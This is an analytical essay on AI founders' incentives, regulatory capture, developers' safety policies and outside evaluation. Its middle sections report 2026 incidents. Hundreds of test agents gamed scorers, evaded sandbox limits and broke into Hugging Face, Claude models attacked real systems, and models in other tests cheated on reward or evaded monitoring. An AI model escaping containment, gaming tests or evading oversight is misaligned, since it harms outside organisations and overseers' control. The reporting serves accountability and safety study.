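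The founders' behaviour doesn't fit the theory well either. Amodei has made the most alarming forecast about white-collar jobs of any frontier developer except Musk. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that AI could go "quite wrong". According to *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, the concerns he listed were privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects. He would have been unlikely to list these if he were trying to distract senators from present harms. Americans also turned against data centers in 2026, the year warnings of extinction reached their largest audience.

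An experiment on readers can't show what happens in a legislature, where time is short and a committee that spends the spring on superintelligence may not get to facial recognition. Companies could benefit from that without having planned it. But there is little evidence so far that present harms have received less attention as a result.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means rules shaped to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Berkowitz reported that Chamath Palihapitiya complained, among other things, that Amodei's September essay made the case to "stop open source", meaning models that anyone can download and change. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026)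 also blames fear of superintelligence for making AI more consolidated and less transparent.

Anthropic's requests mostly exempt small companies, whereas a company seeking protection from competitors would be expected to ask for rules that are expensive for small ones. The California transparency law it backed in 2025 puts its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, and Anthropic's June 2026 proposal has a similar threshold. But a threshold doesn't help a company that has just crossed it. If complying cost a hypothetical $50 million a year, that would be 10% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold but less than 0.1% for Anthropic, whose revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

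Amodei's proposed limits on the rate of progress could protect the leaders more directly, because they would make it easier for whoever was ahead at the start to stay ahead. A government power to block unsafe models would also fall hardest on open models, since a developer can't recall one after people have downloaded it. These effects don't mean the rules would be bad. If models are becoming dangerous, there is good reason to regulate the release of ones that can't be recalled. But the rules would help Anthropic whatever its reasons for proposing them.

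According to Longterm Wiki's summary, a 2025 paper in *AI & Society* argues that AI safety rules are especially easy for powerful companies to capture. One reason is probably that regulators would depend on those companies for information about the risks.

Companies can also capture policy by blocking strict rules, and most of the industry's political money seems to have gone to this. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have imposed binding safety duties, and the governor vetoed it. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs backed by OpenAI and the venture capital firm a16z set out to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed for them.

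Two political networks focused their primary spending on Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote an AI safety bill and ran for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that they spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. Leading the Future got its money largely from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. Public First favours regulation and has received money from Anthropic. Bores lost. But in November, most of the money that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent on competitive races went to losing candidates, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).

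AI companies therefore don't all want the same rules. The theory that the whole industry spreads fear to get regulated doesn't easily explain why the industry's largest political network fights regulation. Anthropic may still want rules that would suit it.

In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2026), treats the pacing proposal as business strategy and suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest and most capable model may not be the best way to sell AI. This fits OpenAI, which spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns and would save money if everyone slowed down. It fits Anthropic less well. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, much of which it would presumably owe at any speed. He also reads Anthropic as telling investors in the filing that its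 core plan is recursive self-improvement and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Amodei is therefore asking for legal speed limits on the process his company is counting on to stay competitive. This looks more like an effort to avoid slowing down alone, which Mowshowitz says Anthropic won't do, than a plan to make money from a slowdown.

In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) made the opposite criticism of the September essay, calling its remedies "relatively toothless" and finding no real sign that Anthropic was slowing its own work. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is at least a small sign. Legum and Palihapitiya can't both be fully right, because remedies that do almost nothing wouldn't concentrate enormous power in one company. But they agree that Anthropic has proposed rules it can accept.

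### Alexander's three replies

Alexander first replies to the cynics that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, and notes that Hinton and Bengio both began warning the public in 2023. He also lists people who gave up jobs at AI companies. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to start a nonprofit, later put the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at "50/50". Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. If companies had invented the danger to make money, people who don't profit from it should be less alarmed.

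This is good evidence against a plot, though Alexander overstates it a little. He writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for ten years and began his warnings as he left. The third of the "godfathers", Yann LeCun, isn't worried and now runs a $3 billion AI company. Outsiders also get much of their information about frontier models from developers, so their agreement is not fully independent. Most importantly, the outsiders agree with the founders only about the danger, and many want much stricter remedies, such as Bengio's ban on superintelligence. Anyone who trusts Amodei more about the risk because Bengio agrees with him should also count Bengio's disagreement about remedies as a reason to doubt Amodei's proposals.

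Alexander's second reply is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he debated the risk of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in a discussion with a 62-page record. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could cooperate. That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to the question "How do we win?"

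This nearly rules out the idea that Amodei invented his fear to sell Claude, but it doesn't show that his judgement has stayed the same since he co-founded a company. An experiment in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) helps to explain how a stake could change it. Pairs of people, one as plaintiff and the other as defendant, read the same documents from a lawsuit over a road accident, guessed what a judge had awarded, and tried to settle. They earned a bonus for an accurate guess. When they learned their roles before reading, plaintiffs guessed about $18,500 higher than defendants and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles afterwards, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed. Nobody had a reason to lie about the guess, but people who already had a side read the evidence differently.

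Amodei read the evidence about danger before he had a stake in the answer. But he was already running Anthropic when he decided whether it should race, how much a careful leader helps, and how fast is too fast. Alexander's reply is therefore a much better defense of Amodei's warnings than of his remedies.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, shows how sincere fear can become a reason to race. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was answering a later post by Alexander, which defended a plan for careful companies to build dangerous AI as fast as they can and use their lead to make it safe. He compares this with an openly nationalist argument for beating everyone else to powerful AI. Alexander's plan sounds more thoughtful and less domineering, but in practice "the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing": we are the good guys, so we should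 go faster. If Buterin is right, sincere fear doesn't prevent the behaviour that critics worry about, and may help to justify it.

Alexander's third reply is that these plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb". A company that just wanted more customers could find safer ways to attract them than saying its product may kill people. That warning invites lawsuits, regulation and public anger, and the company can't control how a frightened government responds. Anthropic's own filing discusses possible nationalization.

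This is the weakest of the three replies, because companies do adopt foolish strategies, and this one might have looked clever in 2023, when senators were eager for founders' advice. Warnings could also benefit a company even if it never planned that. But anyone who believes in a plot should be able to explain how warning about the danger gained the founders something that Huang and Nadella didn't get by dismissing it.

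### Bias without lying

Honest people can mislead others through motivated reasoning, as when people playing plaintiffs in a mock lawsuit found their own side's evidence more convincing. They can also mislead by publishing a true but selective record. If a company runs twenty honest safety tests and publishes only the fifteen that went well, readers get the wrong impression even though every published result is correct.

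The best measurements of how much a sponsor's interest can matter come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who paid for them. It reported risk ratios, which divide the share of favourable findings among industry-sponsored studies by the share among the others. The last column of this table applies each ratio to an invented case in which 60 of every 100 other studies favour the product.

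| Finding | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Favourable sponsored studies per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 | 76 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 80 |

The sponsored studies were no worse on standard measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The difference probably came from choices those measures don't cover, such as comparing a drug with a weak rival, picking doses that favor the sponsor's drug or not publishing a bad result. Some of it may not be bias, since companies may only pay for trials of drugs that already look promising. The conclusions of sponsored papers were also less likely to match their results.

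Sponsorship has a real but modest effect on drug trials, which isn't a reason to throw out every sponsored trial. A founder's opinion could easily be more biased. A trial has patients, a control group and often a public plan, while a founder who judges that the world is safer with the company in it has none of these. A drug company also always wants its product to look good, whereas an AI company can gain from seeming either dangerous or safe.

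Self-selection affects whom the public hears from. People who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build mostly don't apply for jobs building it, and some who change their minds leave, as Coxon did. People who think AI safety is nonsense are unlikely to join Anthropic. Those who remain will tend to believe that AI is very dangerous and that their own work makes it less dangerous. Outsiders can therefore learn little from their agreement that the work helps.

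Contracts can make the selection worse. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed, and those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to the shares, but Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and bore his signature. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. In July 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, and said it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Before these terms became public, outsiders could easily have assumed that former staff were silent because they had nothing to complain about.

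### The pressure to reassure

Companies that sell shares, seek customers and want little regulation have good reasons to sound calm about AI's dangers. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing closely and thinks the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". It mentioned extinction only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and tried to sound like a normal business. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25%. An investor who took that figure seriously might have wanted the company to discuss the risk in more detail.

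Altman has sounded more alarmed about AI in public at some times than at others. In early 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us", and that May he signed the extinction statement. In November, he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. By September 2026 he was calling for the industry to slow down. New evidence could explain some of these changes, but he has also had different audiences to satisfy.

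Founders benefit most from a message that combines alarm with reassurance. Investors want to hear that AI is enormously powerful, staff want to hear that the danger is serious, and both want to hear that the company can handle it. Amodei's and Altman's statements often make all three claims. The last claim needs the most outside evidence, because almost every pressure on the two men favours it and outsiders support it least.

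### The critics have interests too

Sacks called Anthropic's warnings self-serving, but The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had himself kept stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI. He denied having a conflict of interest. Palihapitiya was an early investor in Groq, whose chips run open models. Huang sells chips to nearly all the competing AI developers. Musk, who said "Dario is right", runs a company that competes with Anthropic and also rents it data center capacity, according to Berkowitz. Google competes with Anthropic too, but it and Amazon together owned about $316 billion of Anthropic's shares the day after the offering. These interests make it hard to take rivals' praise or criticism at face value.

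Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that after Coxon's resignation, industry insiders and political groups amplified the attacks on people who warned about AI, but concedes that many well-funded groups promote the warnings too. Some of these groups' money comes from people with stakes in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded AI safety research for many years, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, also invested in Anthropic. Both were worried about AI before the company existed, so the investments don't explain their concern, but a nonprofit that depends on either man might hesitate to call for Anthropic to close. The founders' pledge could spread this problem, because if they give away tens of billions of dollars, many of the groups best placed to criticise Anthropic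 may be hoping for a grant.

Authors have conflicts of interest too, though the money they make from books is tiny next to a founder's shares. Yudkowsky and Soares sell a book that predicts extinction, and Bender co-wrote one called *The AI Con*. A surprising argument sells more copies than a cautious one. An author who has built a reputation on a position will also find it embarrassing to give up, and pride can bias people as well as money can. Academics have research grants and rivalries, so ignoring everyone with a conflict of interest would leave hardly anyone to listen to.

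### Motives and the danger itself

People's motives matter when we have to take their word for something. If Amodei would say that Anthropic reduces the risk from AI whether or not it did, his saying so is only weak evidence that it does. But how an AI system behaves doesn't depend on who owns shares in it, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares set executives' motives aside when they judge the danger. OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face, whether or not the executives who mentioned it afterwards were trying to raise money.

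Distrusting the founders is not a reason to conclude that the danger is small, though some people do. If a smoke alarm salesman tells you that your kitchen is on fire, his job is a reason to look for smoke yourself, but it isn't evidence that there is no fire. Someone who ignored everything the founders have said would still have other evidence about AI, including incidents, tests run by outsiders and the opinions of researchers who own no shares.

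## Whether developers have shown they can prevent the harms they describe

AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities so that they can add safeguards before release. In the summer of 2026, some of these tests caused harm when models that could hack broke into the computers of organisations unconnected to the tests. Developers had warned for years about AI systems acting outside their control and had promised to prepare for it.

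### The summer's incidents

In July OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It had meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but they found ways around both restrictions. They broke into Hugging Face, and then into part of OpenAI's research network. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

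The agents were mostly trying to cheat. Many had tasks that nobody could solve, and they hoped to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They had misunderstood the scorer, so days of hacking did not raise their scores. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. A few refused to take part, but more than 90% of those active on the board at its height joined in.

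According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related outage on 5 July didn't know how significant that behavior was. They fixed the outage, accidentally wiped the agents' message board, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new board within days. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and two days later the company told the public that its models were responsible for the break-in.

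OpenAI already had software that reads a model's reasoning and looks for misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be slightly optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the incident. The models also ran without ChatGPT's instructions and controls. In later tests, those safeguards made attacks on computer infrastructure over 100 times rarer. So OpenAI knew that models cheat and had tools that would probably have helped, but it hadn't used them where the danger was greatest.

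The outside investigation greatly changed public understanding of the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that people had previously thought one or two agents were responsible. But OpenAI set the period the investigators studied, and their agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the company's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes would work. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them.

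Anthropic started checking its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that an outside partner had mistakenly left the test environment open to the internet, while Anthropic's instructions told Claude it had no internet access. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while a newer one stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into this difference because the models were doing different tasks.

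Anthropic's explanation changed over the next month. On 30 July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed two alignment problems. The models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier safety reports, so it had foreseen the behaviour but hadn't prevented it.

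Between those two posts, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The 31 August post then disclosed that Anthropic had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's first account was also incomplete. By the end of July, the company had found that the agents had reached more outside services than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). Both companies deserve credit for correcting themselves, but a developer's first explanation of an accident is evidently provisional.

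### Promises and revisions

Three developers have published policies on what they would do when their models became dangerous. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would need, and said Anthropic would pause if those safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies have since rewritten their policies.

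| Date | Policy | Added or strengthened | Weakened or dropped | Reason given for weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Safeguards for each capability level, and a pause if they aren't ready | | |
| Dec 2023 | OpenAI, first version | No release above "medium" risk, and no further development above "high" | | |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, first version | Regular tests for critical capability levels | | |
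| Oct 2024 | Anthropic, 2.0 | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Full tests every six months instead of three; wider exception if rivals lack safeguards | Frequent tests left too little time to do them well |
| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind, second version | Measures against models that deceive their developers | Following the policy may depend on whether other developers do the same | Safeguards protect society only if all developers have them |
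| Apr 2025 | OpenAI, second version | Clearer criteria for which risks to track | Persuasion no longer tracked; requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without safeguards | Other rules cover persuasion; rivals may not match OpenAI's safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, 2.2 | | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model |
| Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind, third version | Harmful manipulation, and models that resist correction or shutdown | | |
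| Feb 2026 | Anthropic, 3.0 | Regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals | Promise to pause | A careful company that stops alone falls behind |

The biggest change was Anthropic's in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This argument was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

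A more basic problem with the old policy was that nobody could tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) admitted this when it announced version 3.0. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its uncertain results made a weak case for action.

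In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could force it to pause. They disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept. The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without them. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people easily got the impression of a binding commitment, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks the experiment in self-government is over and that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent".

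Anthropic still promises to keep its existing safeguards. It also promises to delay a very capable model if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither condition is met if Anthropic is level with two rivals and one of them is careless, which is the situation Amodei thinks is most dangerous. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

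Anthropic has kept adjusting the policy. In July 2026 it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see its risk reports in full, and instead required that at least 200 employees do, because some of the information was so sensitive. It also redefined the threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to cross it is for progress to run at twice the expected rate, plausibly because of automation. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark progress had sped up 1.9-fold, just short of this, though the two may not measure quite the same thing. Because it is so hard to tell when the threshold has been crossed, it can't do much to stop a company that wants to continue.

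### Slowing down at a cost

OpenAI stopped part of its work when it reached one of its own thresholds. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have "Critical" hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing development at that point while it worked out further safeguards. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

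The pause is good evidence that a written commitment can affect what a company does, but it was short. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its finding. OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough. It had also already shut down many research systems because of the Hugging Face attack, so it had to repair its security whether or not Astra had crossed a line.

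Amodei has published a list of decisions in which he says Anthropic put safety or principle ahead of business. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that they include holding Mythos back for four months and turning away companies under Chinese control. Keeping a powerful hacking model from the public probably gave defenders some time, but the restriction may not have held. Days after a small group of partners got the model in April, Anthropic was investigating a report that unauthorised people had accessed it through an outside vendor, according to Jungco (2026) in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*.

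Some of Anthropic's lesser-known sacrifices are easier to connect to safety. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Anthropic reported all this in its August post, so the public has only the company's word for it, but the details are specific and some are embarrassing, such as its admission that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments.

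These cases show that developers will give up weeks or months of progress. In November, for example, Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the whole industry to gain an extra year or two. No company has yet given up close to that much time on its own, and Anthropic now explains in its policy why it probably wouldn't.

### What the techniques can do

Even a long delay helps only if researchers can use it to make AI safer. Amodei has put much of his hope in interpretability, the attempt to understand what a model is doing by studying its internal activity. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027.

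Amodei's researchers have since narrowed their aims, with about a year left to meet his goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team was shifting from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Complete explanations have proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text is going better, and Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on it. But the team says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

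Alignment training has produced some encouraging results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though they had been trained to give advice rather than to face dilemmas themselves. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised test scores, but separate audits found no improvement. A developer who trains against known failures can therefore get excellent scores without making the model much safer in general. In an update gloomier than the May paper, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

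In an experiment described in its August post, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that models could cheat in. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tried to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic's released models did all of this to a lesser degree in the same simulations, which suggests that cleaning up training environments prevents some serious misbehaviour. However, other AI models simulated the computer systems, and a model may act differently when the systems are real. The break-ins at three organisations happened even though Anthropic had been cleaning up its environments for months.

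Tests from outside the companies show that the results are uneven. In early December the security company Gray Swan tested AI agents in 25 scenarios where they could cheat, and published its findings in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
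| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI had the worst incident of the summer but the best score in December. It says it improved alignment at every stage of Astra's training, and the first GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the company. Gray Swan's result is consistent with that claim. But after the summer, OpenAI had strong reason to train specifically against cheating, and Kutasov and colleagues' work suggests that such gains may be narrow.

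Even 0.8% is a lot when a company runs agents in large numbers. If each run were independent, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 runs would be

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

and 10,000 runs would include about 80 cheats. Gray Swan chose scenarios that tempt a model to cheat, so the rate in ordinary work is presumably lower. On the other hand, agents that can talk to each other aren't independent, and in July most of those on the message board followed the others into the attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that month. Developers can clearly make cheating much rarer, but nobody has shown that they can make it rare enough for agents on that scale.

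### Which practices spread

According to Amodei's theory of a race to the top, rivals copy a careful company's practices. Written safety policies are the best example. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind followed five months after that. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that had adopted similar policies by early 2026. Some developers also copied Anthropic's filters against questions about biological weapons.

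Competition for staff and customers may explain why OpenAI moved so quickly, but governments were also pushing developers to publish safety policies. Britain asked leading developers to do so before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework days before a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to have one by February 2025. Meta and xAI, Musk's AI company, published theirs that month, 17 months after Anthropic. They would have had little reason to wait for a government deadline if their main fear had been losing researchers to Anthropic.

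California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish such policies, so a new one is no longer evidence that developers are competing on safety. Anthropic can still claim some credit, because lawmakers built on the voluntary versions. That may be the most useful thing the race to the top has done, although it took laws to bind careless companies.

Disclosure of accidents spread much faster. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic reported its own incidents nine days later, and Meta disclosed a similar one in early August, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long, since Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it. Anthropic had more choice, because the organisations that Claude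 broke into hadn't noticed. It went looking for the incidents because of what OpenAI had published, so OpenAI set the example here, as it had with its loss curve in November.

More burdensome safety practices have spread less, and exceptions to safety policies have spread too. Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three leading developers changed their policies to let their own practices depend on what their rivals did. No one has shown that they copied one another, and they may have noticed the same problem independently. Each company's safeguards now depend partly on its least careful competitor, as in a race to the bottom.

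Williams and Freund worried that others would use Anthropic's retreat in February 2026 as an excuse to weaken their own promises. OpenAI could have done so in August, when Astra seemed to reach the critical level, but it paused anyway. This is only one case, and OpenAI was under heavy pressure after the Hugging Face attack. Still, it counts against the idea that once one company drops a promise, all the others will too.

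The theory predicts safer models as well as better paperwork, but the gap between developers on Gray Swan's test is still huge. SpaceX's model cheated in about half of all runs. Google's two models also differed widely, so a company that knows how to build a fairly honest model may still release one that usually cheats when it can. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an older generation, and Google may have fixed the problem since, but customers can still choose it, and many will care more about price than honesty.

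### Risk in a world without Anthropic

Amodei's claim that Anthropic lowers the total risk from AI depends heavily on guesses about a world without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe in that world would be 20%. Anthropic's influence on rivals lowers the risk by 6 percentage points, its own models add 3, and its acceleration of the AI race adds 4. The total is 21%, so Anthropic has made things slightly worse. If the acceleration adds only 2 points, the total is 19% and Anthropic has helped. Reasonable people could easily disagree by 2 points about the effect of the acceleration.

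Comparing ten years in a world with Anthropic to ten years in a world without it might still not show whether the company reduced the risk of catastrophe. If the risk over that time were 10% with Anthropic and 20% without it, there would be a 72% chance (0.9 × 0.8) that neither world had a catastrophe. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that Amodei's strategy works.

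Indirect evidence could still narrow the range. Rivals' internal documents might show why they adopted a practice, and whether they discussed Anthropic, a government or an accident. Researchers who turned down other companies could say what reason they gave, which would test Amodei's account of recruiting. His account would also gain support if companies that lose many researchers to Anthropic change their practices sooner than those that lose few.

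Evidence about speed matters just as much but gets less attention. Release dates and spending plans could show whether OpenAI and Google hurried after a strong Claude model came out. If Google's managers approved a larger training run because of Claude, that should be weighed against any safety practice Google copied. The companies hold nearly all of these records. Anthropic could publish its recruiting data on its own, but so far it has offered mainly Amodei's recollections.

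## What outside experts and institutions know and can check

Developers know things about their models that outsiders don't. This knowledge is unique only if outsiders couldn't work it out from the same records. Otherwise it is just unshared, and the companies can fix that by giving outsiders access to the records.

The best test so far was METR's study, between August and October 2026, of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the staff's use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and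 October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

A small outside team from METR was able to answer one of the hardest questions about a frontier developer in less than three months, though its answer was uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it. On this question, the company's advantage came mostly from data it hadn't shared. People who train models every day surely also know things they have never written down, but METR could learn some of that by interviewing them.

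### Who knows what

How much outsiders depend on the companies varies with the question.

| Question | Outsiders who know about it | What they need from developers |
|---|---|---|
| What can a model do? | METR, the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The model, well before release |
| Would it work against its developers? | Apollo Research, METR | Training records and logs of internal use |
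| What will happen to jobs? | Labor economists, employers, workers | Data on what customers use AI for |
| How will governments and voters react? | Political scientists, historians | Very little |
| How much risk is acceptable? | The public and its representatives | An honest account of the risk |

Nobody is an expert on how much risk other people should accept, although experts can tell the public how large the risk seems to be.

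The International AI Safety Report aims to summarize the scientific evidence. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and some 30 governments nominate its advisory panel. Editions came out in 2025 and February 2026. The report reviews published research, and its contributors have no power to inspect companies, so it largely omits what developers keep private.

### What evaluators have found

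In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Doubling the pace was one way to cross Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

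METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the call was.

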